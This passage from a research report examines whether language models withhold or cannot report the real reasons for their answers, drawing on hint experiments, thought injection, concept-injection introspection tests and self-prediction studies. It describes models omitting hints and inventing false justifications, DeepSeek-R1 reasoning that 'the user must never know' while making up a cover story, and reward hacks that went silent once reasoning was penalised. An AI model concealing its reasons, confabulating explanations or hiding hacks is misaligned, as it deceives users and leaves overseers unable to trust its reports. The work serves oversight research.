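With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three smaller models, even though they did not mention the professor in their reasoning. With metadata, which gives the answer away, the direct effect was generally larger.

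Macar and colleagues found something similar when they moved reasoning influenced by a hint into a prompt without one, sentence by sentence. The hinted answer usually became gradually more likely, with no single sentence responsible. The word "Wait", which often marks a model rechecking its work, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. They describe the result as "nudged reasoning", in which the model really tries to solve the problem but the hint keeps biasing its reasoning.

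This evidence refutes the claim that a chain of thought which omits a hint is always an excuse made up afterwards, but it does not show that such reasoning explains the cause of the answer well. Reasoning can pass all of these tests by leading the model to the wrong answer. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the hinted model took "electrical path" to mean a physical path that must be kept clear. A reader would see an odd mistake and have no reason to suspect a hint.

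Zaman and Srivastava accept the hint experiment as a test of whether a model reports a known influence. This report needs it only for that purpose, so "disclosure rate" is the better name. Their results also help distinguish withholding from inability, because they show how the hint acted. A model nudged at many small steps may have no information about the overall effect, even though the hint is in its prompt. That explanation for not reporting the influence is less plausible when the hint acts directly and the reasoning makes no difference.

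### From omission to motive

After the correction for chance, a model switching its answer without mentioning the suspected influence is good evidence of influence and omission, the first and third conditions for strategic withholding. It is not evidence that the model had access to its reasons or a motive for withholding them, although researchers sometimes treat it that way.

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) planted hints in questions for 11 models, which mentioned the hints in 20.7% of trials. That figure includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and so had no influence to report. Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them. In 99.4% of trials the model said it had noticed one, and Mehta concluded that models see the hints and choose not to report them.

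The follow-up question cannot support that conclusion. It tells the model what to look for, so the model can find the hint by rereading the prompt, without knowing how the hint affected its answer. Models also report hints that are not there, as they did in 68.2% of control trials when Mehta instructed them in advance to look for hints and report them. Even if a model did know about the hint's effect, it could have left that out because it was trained not to disclose it.

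The multiplication in *CRoS* is more suspicious. The model had the right numbers but wrote the hinted result, which is hard to explain as gradual bias. Yet a model hiding where it got the figure would write the same line as one that has merely learned to copy any answer it finds in metadata.

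## Checking whether the model states the reason elsewhere

What a model writes outside its final answer can help show whether it is withholding its reasons or cannot report them. A reasoning model can reread its whole chain of thought while composing the answer. Suppose the model writes in its chain of thought that the metadata lists a figure and that it will use that figure, then presents the figure in its answer as the result of a calculation. The real reason was available to the model when it gave the false one, so in this case it was almost certainly able to report it.

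The inference only works if the model gives the factor as a reason in its chain of thought and doesn't just mention it. That reason must also be the real one, since a chain of thought can contain motives that had no effect, like the sentences about survival in the blackmail test. Researchers can ensure this by planting a hint. The reasoning must also still be in the model's context (the text it can read) when it gives the second account. This is always true within a single response, but may not be in a later turn.

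If a model leaves a reason out of its explanation but states it elsewhere, this shows that the model had access to the reason and omitted it. It doesn't show whether the model did so because of the consequences of stating the reason or out of a trained habit. If the reason appears nowhere, the test is inconclusive.

### Hints that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer

Young made the largest count of such mismatches, classifying 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight models followed a misleading hint. Young searched the reasoning and the answer separately for keywords tied to each type of hint.

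| Where the keywords appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

If mentions of a hint in the reasoning and in the answer were unrelated, about 4% of cases would fall in the answer-only row. The actual figure is far lower, so when an answer mentions a hint, the reasoning almost always mentions it too.

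The reasoning-only share ranges from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B never included a keyword in its answers, though its reasoning contained one in 93.0% of its 819 cases.

Young read more than 60 cases to see how answers came to omit the hints. Among the models with the highest rates of omission, the answer was usually just a letter. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that A was right, noticed that the answer key said C, decided to go with C and wrote only "C". That answer hides the hint from the user, but it doesn't give a false reason, because it gives no reason at all. The model may have thought the question called for only a letter.

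Answers that give a substitute reason are more worrying. On a question about diabetic patients with catheters, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the case for B in its reasoning but answered D, the hinted option. It justified D with an explanation about dilute urine that appeared nowhere in its reasoning. Young calls this a confabulated justification. But the model could reread its reasoning, which pointed away from D, so it was better placed to give a true account than Haiku was when explaining its sum.

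Young describes keyword matching as conservative because it misses paraphrases, but it also produces false matches. The keywords include "consistent", "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in ordinary reasoning about a science question. Most false matches will be in the reasoning, because it is typically thousands of tokens long while the answer may be one letter.

The keywords also miss some plain disclosures in the answers. On the same catheter question, Step-3.5-Flash wrote in its answer that D was correct "as indicated by the provided answer key". Young treats this as laundering because the answer omits that the key was obtained without permission. A user would still learn where the answer came from, yet the quoted text contains none of that hint's keywords ("unauthorized", "stolen", "leaked" and "confidential"). Qwen3.5-27B wrote that it chose an option "to satisfy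 the automated grading system", which Young offers as an example of openness. The quoted part of that answer contains none of the grader keywords either.

Accidental matches in the reasoning and missed disclosures in the answers both inflate the 55.4%. Responses cut off by a length limit may add up to three more percentage points. In some of the counted cases, the model clearly had a reason and left it out of its answer, but the percentage is a poor estimate of how many.

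### Whether the omissions look strategic

If models left out hints to protect themselves, they should leave out the embarrassing ones most often. The results only partly fit this explanation. The reasoning-only share is higher when the hint is an answer key obtained without permission (62.7%) than when it is a professor's opinion (38.7%), but it is highest when the hint claims that the model gave the same answer earlier (72.2%).

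These averages mix different models, though. GPT-OSS-120B, which never mentions a hint in its answers, contributed 422 cases to the grader hints and only 71 to the professor hints. Within some models the pattern reverses. OLMo-3.1-32B left the professor's opinion out of its answer in 97.4% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 97.6%, the highest rate in each model for any hint with more than 50 cases. A professor's opinion is about the least embarrassing hint in the set to admit using, so these two models seem to leave hints out regardless of what they are.

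That fits Young's untested hypothesis that the gap is a side effect of rewarding only the final answer, rather than deception. But the hypothesis doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1, which owes much of its reasoning ability to rewards for correct answers, is one of the most open models at 23.7%, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, from the same company, is at 92.5%.

Young also found that GPT-OSS-120B planned not to state "D is false" in its final reasoning "to avoid confusion". Young considers this direct evidence that the model was planning to suppress something. The omission was certainly deliberate, but it concerned a false answer option rather than a hint, and the model's stated aim was clarity. The remark is therefore weak evidence of why models leave out hints.

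### Planting a reason in the model's reasoning

With an ordinary hint, someone has to judge whether the reasoning credits it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, avoided this by writing part of the reasoning themselves. Their method, which they call thought injection, works as follows:

1. Ask the model for a list, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein appears more than 99% of the time.
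2. Ask again, but insert a passage into the model's reasoning which says, in the first person, that it should leave Einstein out, and why. The model carries on from there as if it had written the passage.
3. Ask, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?"
4. Have another language model judge whether the reply gives the planted reason and presents it as the model's own.

The planted reasons were either plausible or extreme. One plausible reason was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. The extreme reason was that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. Hao and colleagues used 50 such lists and ran each one 100 times per model with each kind of reason.

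| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Item still listed, plausible reason | Reason disclosed, extreme | Reason disclosed, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without the planted text, all three models included the item more than 99% of the time, so the text worked. When the models did not disclose the reason, they either avoided the question or offered another explanation, such as wanting a variety of fields. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 93.6% of 500 replies.

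The disclosure rates may be a little low. Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the follow-up question in runs where the answer changed, and in another that they asked it in all 30,000 runs. If they asked it in every run, some models had to explain why they left out an item they had actually listed. Excluding those runs, and assuming none of them counted as a disclosure, raises DeepSeek-R1's rates to about 7% and 63% and Qwen3-235B's to about 19% and 76%, which widens the gap between extreme and plausible reasons.

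The study's most useful result is that Qwen3-235B gave the plausible reason 70.9% of the time and the extreme one 17.9% of the time. Both kinds of reason were in the same part of the conversation, in the same first-person voice, and the model was asked the same question about them. If it could not retrieve a reason from its earlier reasoning, it should have failed about equally often with both. It seems able to report what its reasoning said, but to withhold a reason that would make it look bad.

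Some of the gap may come from lucky guesses. One plausible reason for leaving Coca-Cola off a list of famous beverage companies was that its marketing had been linked to unhealthy sugar consumption. A model with no memory of the planted text might well guess that reason, and the judge would count it as disclosure, but nobody would guess hatred of humans. The experiment has no control for this, such as showing a model the finished list without the planted reasoning and asking the same question.

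Trained non-disclosure could also produce the gap. Post-training strongly discourages models from expressing hatred, so a model may avoid repeating "I hate humans" regardless of the consequences. The drop is good evidence against inability, at least for Qwen3-235B, but it does not show that the model was thinking about consequences.

Hao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for the most important American presidents, and put a hateful instruction to leave out Abraham Lincoln in the user's message, the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer gives the model), or the model's own reasoning. When the instruction was in the user's message, the model later explained that the user had told it to leave Lincoln out. In the other two cases, it made up historical criteria instead, even though it had the same words to read. This is a single case, but it suggests that whether the model discloses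 a reason depends on whose reason it would appear to be. That could also be a trained habit, since the model can repeat a user's instruction without claiming the hatred as its own.

### Whether the model could still read the planted reason

All of this assumes that the planted passage was still in context when the follow-up question came. It may not have been, because the standard chat formats for DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 models delete earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message. The model would then have access only to the original question and its own list, so it could not disclose the planted reason, and low disclosure rates would be evidence of inability.

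The paper's appendices print two full conversations with DeepSeek-R1, including the reasoning from the first turn. In one, the model's reasoning after the follow-up question refers to its "earlier decision to exclude Einstein purely out of personal resentment toward humanity". The model could not have worked out that motive from the list, so the passage was in context in that conversation.

Hao and colleagues do not state whether the same was true of the 30,000 main runs, but their results suggest it was. Qwen3-235B gave the extreme reason in 17.9% of runs, which would be almost impossible if it had seen only the list. Even Qwen3-8B, which averaged 1.0%, gave it in 24 of 100 runs for one of the lists, too many to be explained by the judge's errors.

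The conversation that settles the question for DeepSeek-R1 also contains an apparent confession. The model wrote, "But I can't reveal that irrational bias." It decided to claim that the list focused on work from later in the century, and ended with the thought that "the user must never know". This appears to meet all four conditions for strategic withholding.

There is reason for caution about the motive, because the system prompt in these conversations told the model that its thinking was private and that users could not see it without the model's permission. A model could take that as an instruction not to share its reasoning. The main runs may have used the same prompt, since one of the disclosures that Hao and colleagues quote elsewhere in the paper mentions a "private 'think' section (which you can't see)".

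The other reason is that the planted passage was an obscene rant by a narrator who hates humanity, and the model continued in the same style. "Still, the satisfaction of erasing him lingers" reads like a villain's line. Hao and colleagues conclude that the model adopted the hatred as part of its identity, but a model merely continuing a character would produce the same text. The conversation proves that DeepSeek-R1 had access to the reason, but it is much weaker evidence that the model had its own motive for hiding it.

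In its reasoning in the second conversation, the model describes the list as "intentionally provocative" and works out how to defend it, without mentioning hatred. An overseer who searched this follow-up reasoning for a confession would find none, and would have to compare it with the reasoning from the first turn.

### What the activation analysis adds

Hao and colleagues also looked for signs of deception in the activations of Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the three models. They built a direction for each of three traits (sycophancy, evil and dishonesty) by contrasting activations that do and do not reflect the trait. They measured how closely the model's activations while explaining its omissions lined up with each direction. For extreme reasons, the highest correlations were 0.56 for sycophancy, 0.44 for evil and 0.41 for dishonesty. They concluded that the false explanations reflect structured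 patterns related to sycophancy and deception.

These numbers cannot support that conclusion. Each is the strongest alignment found for any of the 50 listed items, so it is weak evidence about the typical explanation. Any deception probe also needs a comparison with honest explanations, and none is given, although Qwen3-8B gave about 700 honest explanations when the reason was plausible. The values for extreme and plausible reasons are almost identical (0.56 and 0.54 for sycophancy, 0.41 both times for dishonesty), even though the model disclosed plausible reasons 14 times as often, so the measure is probably picking up something other than whether the model discloses its reason.

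The most obvious explanation for the alignment with sycophancy is tone. When asked why it left out Einstein, DeepSeek-R1 praised the question and agreed that the user was right to notice. If Qwen3-8B responds similarly, its activations would align with sycophancy whether or not its explanation was true. The dishonesty direction, which ought to matter most, scored lowest of the three.

### How penalties on the reasoning undermine the test

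Comparing channels works only if the model writes in its reasoning what it leaves out of its answer. Training can stop the model from doing this, as Google found by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks earn a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task properly.

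Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports results from a small training run that did not produce a production model. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but the hacking itself did not decline. Features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

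If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while acknowledged ones fell only from 89 to 80, a much smaller decline than the 61% drop suggests. Much of that drop may come from the model discussing its hacks more briefly. An overseer who tracked the vocabulary would have seen what looked like a large improvement while silent hacks quadrupled.

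In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, but we can't tell from one pair of small runs how large the effect would be in a production model.

A penalty like this targets the thoughts an evaluator most needs to see, and it moves cases from "reasoning only" to "neither" in Young's table. Before the penalty, an evaluator could find a hack in the reasoning, see that the answer left it out, and rule out that the model was unable to report it. Afterwards, the same hack appears in neither the reasoning nor the answer, so the evaluator can no longer tell whether the model is hiding it.

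Silent hacks may have different causes. The model may have learned to plan a hack without writing the plan down, in which case it might still be able to report it. But the penalty also favours hacks that need no explicit plan, because those leave nothing in the reasoning to penalise. Under this penalty, a model that could once have stated its reason for hacking could end up hacking by reflex, unable to tell that it was doing so.

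Some models can also keep things out of their reasoning on request. Cheng says that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, controls its chain of thought better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for measuring it did not yet exist. If a model has this control, a chain of thought that shows no sign of a hidden reason is weaker evidence that the model isn't withholding one.

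Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal, and Dragan and Popa gave this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. An evaluator who wants to compare channels therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model. Because of the accident, the evaluator should be less reassured when Mythos Preview's reasoning contains nothing suspicious, but the evidence from the leaked database answer is no weaker, since the model wrote down both the leak and its motive.

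## Testing whether the model can detect its own internal states

A model can reread a reason that researchers plant in its context, so a correct report of that reason doesn't show that it can report anything that never appears as text. To test that, researchers have to plant the cause inside the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced a way of doing so, called concept injection, and tried it on Anthropic's Claude models. It works as follows:

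1. Choose a word such as "bread", send the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", and record the activations in one layer just before it replies.
2. Subtract the average activations for the same prompt with other words. The difference, v, is a steering vector. Adding it to the model's activations makes the concept of bread more active.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its neural network and will do so on half of the trials.
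4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. From just before this question until the end of the reply, replace the layer's activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the injection.
5. Repeat the conversation without the vector, to see how often the model claims an injection when there is none.

Lindsey did this with 50 random words and had another Claude model grade the replies. A reply succeeded only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before the word appeared. The order matters because a model that has just written an out-of-place word could infer from its own reply that something is wrong. In one case, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", broke off, and then reported an injection.

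### Results with Claude

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, then Anthropic's most capable models, succeeded on about 20% of trials. None of the released models that Lindsey tested claimed to detect an injected concept in 100 trials without one. At low injection strengths, the models most often failed by denying that they detected anything, though the concept still influenced the wording of some denials. With "ocean" injected, a model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the concept dominated the response, and a model injected with "vegetables" wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

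The 20% figure comes from the layer and strength that worked best, with a prompt that told the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it was aware of the injected concept. Asking a model about an ordinary decision is closer to this second test.

Injection might also make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. But *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, injection also pushed the model towards "yes" on a factual question, and this shift was almost perfectly correlated with the shift on the question about injected thoughts (a correlation of 0.999).

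Some later studies avoid the problem by asking the model where a concept was injected. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, kept the text the same, injected a concept at one of ten positions, and asked the model which one. A general push towards "yes" doesn't help the model answer that question, which is why *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes this kind of task as a more specific measure. In three model families, Zou and colleagues traced the reports to two small groups of components in the attention layers.

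### What counts as introspection

Lindsey counts a report as introspective if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description of the internal state is true.
- Grounding: the description depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because training taught it to say so is accurate but fails this criterion.
- Internality: the state influences the description directly, without passing through text the model has already written and could reread.
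- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the state as a state of its own before describing it. A model steered towards "love" might begin a sentence with "I am thinking about" and end it with "love" without having registered anything.

Successful trials are good evidence of the first three, but the evidence for the fourth is indirect. Saying "yes, I detect a thought" requires a step beyond turning the concept of bread into the word "bread", and Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments do not show what that step is.

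Singh and colleagues set two requirements. The first is privileged access: the model must have information about itself that an outsider with the same inputs and outputs could not obtain as reliably. The second, which they call second-order computation, is that the model must represent its state as a state. To show the difference, they describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule's reports could be accurate and depend on information that is not in the prompt, but the rule does not represent activations as activations.

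They then re-examined two kinds of experiment. In the first, Li Ji-An and colleagues had shown models sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with one of two labels derived from the models' own activations, and asked them to label new sentences. Simple classifiers predicted the labels as well as the models did. The classifiers saw only the words as they stood before the model's first layer processed them.

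The same thing happened with labels for how strongly a model favoured a fact learned in training (e.g. Paris is the capital of France) over a false claim in the prompt (e.g. Rome is the capital of France). Llama 3 70B had predicted one set of these labels with 46% accuracy. A classifier given only pairs of names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50%.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the models used the shortcut by removing it. They scrambled the labels used to pick out a direction in the activations, so that the direction had no connection to the meaning of the sentences. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have scored by always choosing the more common label. This is good evidence that the models had been classifying the sentences by meaning. It is weaker evidence that they lack access to their own states in general, since a model might be able to report states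 that mean something to it but not an arbitrary direction.

### Noticing that something is unusual

Concept injection meets the first requirement because the prompt is the same with and without the vector. Singh and colleagues object that in Lindsey's trials an injection always coincided with an unusual internal state, so a model could succeed by noticing only that something was unusual. They added "gaslight" trials, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without injecting anything.

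Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original kinds of trial, but they often reported an injection on gaslight trials too. That alone is only weak evidence against them, because the only other answer available was that nothing had happened. A fairer test added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama then scored near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result but failed the three-option test.

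Models that process images make similar mistakes. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Gemma 3 27B while showing it a blank grey picture. At twice the usual injection strength, the model reported the concept as an object in the picture 51% of the time. With one rewording of the prompt, it reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects, even though nothing had been injected. The thoughts it named were associations with the objects, such as "temptation" for an apple.

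An evaluator who wants to tell withholding from inability can ignore the second requirement, because access requires only that the information reach the self-report. Even the crude rule about activation size would achieve that. If a model had such a rule but was trained to deny the rule's output, it would be withholding something it could report.

The confusion about sources also matters because an evaluator wants to know far more than that something is unusual, and the real reasons for a model's decisions may not be unusual at all. The loan model that learned to describe some nationalities more critically was doing what its training had made normal, so a mechanism that only detects anomalies would not detect this.

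### Whether the model knows what was injected

The model might still have information about the concept itself. *Tests of llm introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* argues that naming the concept is weak evidence of this, because a vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model has noticed anything. The model's claim that something was injected is better evidence, since bread has no obvious link to being injected. However, a later note in the post concedes that this part of the test may not be reliable either.

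Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested separately whether a model can detect that a concept was injected and whether it can name the concept. They used 821 concepts and two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection in the 30 and 50 trials without one. At each model's best layer, Qwen3 detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, counting only coherent replies. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

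Some of these detections are doubtful. At one setting, Qwen3 also agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts in itself more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a real effect remains at such settings. At many other layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

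The wrong guesses bore no relation to the injected concepts. Qwen3 made 4,733 of them, and 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most frequent wrong answer. Three further experiments suggested that noticing and naming are separate processes:

- The researchers made the model say the injected word, such as "Bread", in place of "Ok" before they asked the question. This improved naming more than noticing at every layer.
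- They switched the steering off before Qwen3 began to reply. It noticed injections about as often as before, but when the injection was in a later layer it mentioned the concept much less.
- They counted the words before each guess. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while correct ones came later, after about 43 words at one layer.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the mechanism is largely content-agnostic. The model detects that something happened and then works out or makes up what it was, much as Nisbett and Wilson described people doing. Such a report could easily mislead an overseer, because the model's claim that something pushed it towards an answer may come from a real internal signal, while its account of what that was may be a guess.

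The "apple" answers show that models guess when they don't know, but reveal less about the cases where a model was right. The second experiment is also more favourable to the models than the conclusion suggests. With injections in layers 20 to 40, switching the steering off did not significantly change how often Qwen3 mentioned the concept, so some information about the concept had carried over into the reply.

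### Recovering the concept after the injection ends

*Introspection or entropy?* reports a test in which 14 open models seemed unable to detect a concept injected into them. Each was asked whether it detected a thought about a named concept while a vector for either that concept or a different one was injected. For example, a model might be asked about "oceans" while "masquerades" was injected. No model was significantly more inclined to say yes when the question named the injected concept. The post proposes that models can still appear to detect injected concepts because injection makes them less sure of their default "no", and the vector, which is still active, then makes them name the concept.

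A researcher behind a rival study, *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), objected in a comment on the post that this test left the steering on while the models answered. The researcher said this adds noise and makes it impossible to tell whether a model recognized the concept or the vector directly affected its answer. *Latent Introspection* applied the vector only during a scripted first exchange, then removed it before asking Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. Any information about the concept had to come from the activations the model had stored for the earlier text.

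With the best of 24 prompts, the model's predictions carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which concept it was. A general sense that something was odd would carry none. The model assigned 99.9% probability to the right answer for "programming" and 89% for "death", but it never identified "cats" or "bread". When the prompt accurately described the experiment, the predictions carried 0.61 bits, or 1.05 if the prompt also explained how a model might access its earlier states.

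Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of the steering could make a concept more likely without the model recognising that something had happened to it. This objection matters for whether the model introspects in the strong sense, but less for whether it can access the information, because if the right question reliably brings out the right concept, the information has reached the report by some route. The bigger weakness is that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read these predictions from layer 62 of 64, where the information was stronger than in the model's actual output.

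The image study also supports the defenders. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected concepts into Gemma 3 27B and asked it either about injected thoughts or for the first word that came to mind. It named the exact concept 31.3% of the time when asked about thoughts and 3.3% when asked for a word. If the vector were just forcing the word out, the second question should have worked at least as well. But of the six models tested, only Gemma showed such an advantage. Its success rate, counting near-synonyms, also fell from 34.7% to 2.7% when the picture showed an unrelated object.

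*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts, and its findings fit both sides' results. Soon after the injection, a very large number of components each respond weakly to particular kinds of disturbance. Some are specific to a concept, such as one that responds to geological terms and helps when the concept is "granite". Together, these components suppress a later set of "gate" components that otherwise make the model answer no. The gates are largely shared between concepts, so the model's yes-or-no answer can be right without preserving information about which concept triggered it. Naming the concept relies mostly on other, later layers.

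The same study gives a good reason to doubt that Gemma reports detections only because the injection pushes it towards "yes". The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected fairly often and injected the difference between the two vectors in both directions. If one direction only pushed the model towards "yes", the opposite direction should have pushed it towards "no", but in 23.3% of pairs Gemma detected the injection in both directions.

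### What the test adds to a diagnosis

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model for its reasons. He asked Opus 4.1 what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the answer himself, for example "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. If he injected "bread" into the activations for the sentence before the answer, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word. Injecting the concept after the answer did not have this effect. The model's claim about its intention therefore drew on an earlier internal state, although in the published examples it made up its explanation for why the word had come to mind.

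Passing the test shows that a model can sometimes report one kind of internal state, a single concept that researchers have made unusually strong. It does not show that the model can report why it preferred one job applicant to another. If an evaluator catches such a model leaving out a reason, they still need evidence that the model had access to that reason.

Failing the test is also weak evidence that a model lacks the ability to detect its internal states. Even Opus 4.1 failed about four times in five, so an evaluator should expect a few failures from a model that has the ability. Results can also depend heavily on the prompt. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B whether they had injected a concept, the probability of a correct "yes" was 0.3%. Adding an explanation of how a model might access its earlier states raised it to 39.9%, while false alarms rose only from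 0.2% to 0.8%. The same explanation made Llama-3.3-70B less accurate, so evaluators can't safely rely on any single prompt.

A model's failure to report an internal change reveals little about whether the change is present. In a large study with negative results, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open models, all much smaller than those of Lederman and Mahowald, and asked the models whether anything had changed. Their answers scored 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet in two of the models, a probe (a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations) detected the change with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy.

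The information was in the activations, but a model has access to it only if some question could bring it out. A question about confidence brought out a little of it in Qwen2.5-7B. The model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but it reported less confidence when Ferrara had altered its activations, and these confidence reports scored 0.647. An evaluator who had asked only the yes-or-no question would have concluded that the model had no access.

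Researchers also need to test separately whether a model can access the reasons for its decisions. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. Each character had random weights for features such as price and noise, but the training data showed only the choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state the weights, then compared its answers with the weights they inferred from its decisions.

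Early in training, the model's choices followed the intended weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its stated weights matched its behaviour poorly (0.25). Later, the correlation for choices had risen only to 0.92, while the correlation for stated weights had risen to 0.83, even though the model had not been trained to report its weights. Further experiments suggested that reports become accurate when the model stores its preferences in earlier layers, where the parts that put information into words can use them.

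Atkinson and colleagues did not try concept injection on either version, so it isn't known whether the version that could state its weights would be better at noticing an injected concept. The two versions made similar choices, so the choices alone would not have shown which version could explain them.

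## Testing whether a self-description is about the model that gives it

Overseers usually want to know what a model would do, rather than whether it can notice an injected concept. For instance, they may want to know whether it would lie under pressure or give in to a user who insists on a wrong answer. If a model says it would never do such a thing and then does it, the denial looks like a lie, but the model may only have described how AI assistants generally behave, without knowing anything about itself in particular.

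Researchers can use a self-prediction test to check whether a model's self-description is about that model. They measure how often the model does something under many conditions, ask it to predict each rate, and calculate the correlation between the predictions and the measurements (r, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated). In one of Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models answered exam questions in 23 subjects, and a user then insisted that a different option was right. The rate for each subject was the share of correct answers that the model abandoned. Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject. Its prediction scored zero because it didn't show which subjects the model was most likely to give in on.

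### Why a good score proves little

A model can predict its own behaviour well without any self-knowledge. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, point out that if an edit to the prompt changes a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Scoring predictions by correlation avoids this problem, because a constant prediction gets no credit. But most models do badly on the same exam subjects, so a model can still predict its own results from how hard each subject generally is, without any information about how it differs from other models.

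Blandfort and Pawar therefore compared each model's self-predictions with four controls:

- Generic subject: they asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". If the answers are just as accurate, asking the model about itself added nothing.
- Other models' answers: they asked other models about themselves, and checked how well the average answer predicted the behaviour of the model under test.
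- Other models' behaviour: they predicted the model's rates from the rates they had measured in other models, without asking any model anything.
- Best fit: they compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour. Answers based on self-knowledge should fit the model that gave them better than they fit the others.

### The dispute over privileged access

An earlier study, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), used one other model as its control. The researchers finetuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, with questions such as what the second character of its reply to a given prompt would be. They then trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly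 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time, so the advantage did not depend on which model was more capable.

Binder and colleagues also trained the self-predicting GPT-4o to answer more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new questions about itself. Where its behaviour changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. They concluded that models have privileged access to facts about themselves, possibly through self-simulation, in which the model works out internally what it would reply and then reports the property it was asked about.

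A commenter on Binder, Chua and colleagues' forum post, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, proposed a simpler explanation. Training may teach the model to ignore the words "if you were asked" and work out, for example, the third letter of the next country in a list. It would then predict its own answers better than other models do because it gives the same answer to the same question. The researchers replied that a model could still learn something true about itself this way, such as whether it tends to choose the wealth-seeking option.

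The method's narrow coverage matters more to an evaluator than the dispute over its mechanism. Self-simulation within a single pass can only work for short replies, and the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would be swayed, and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama.

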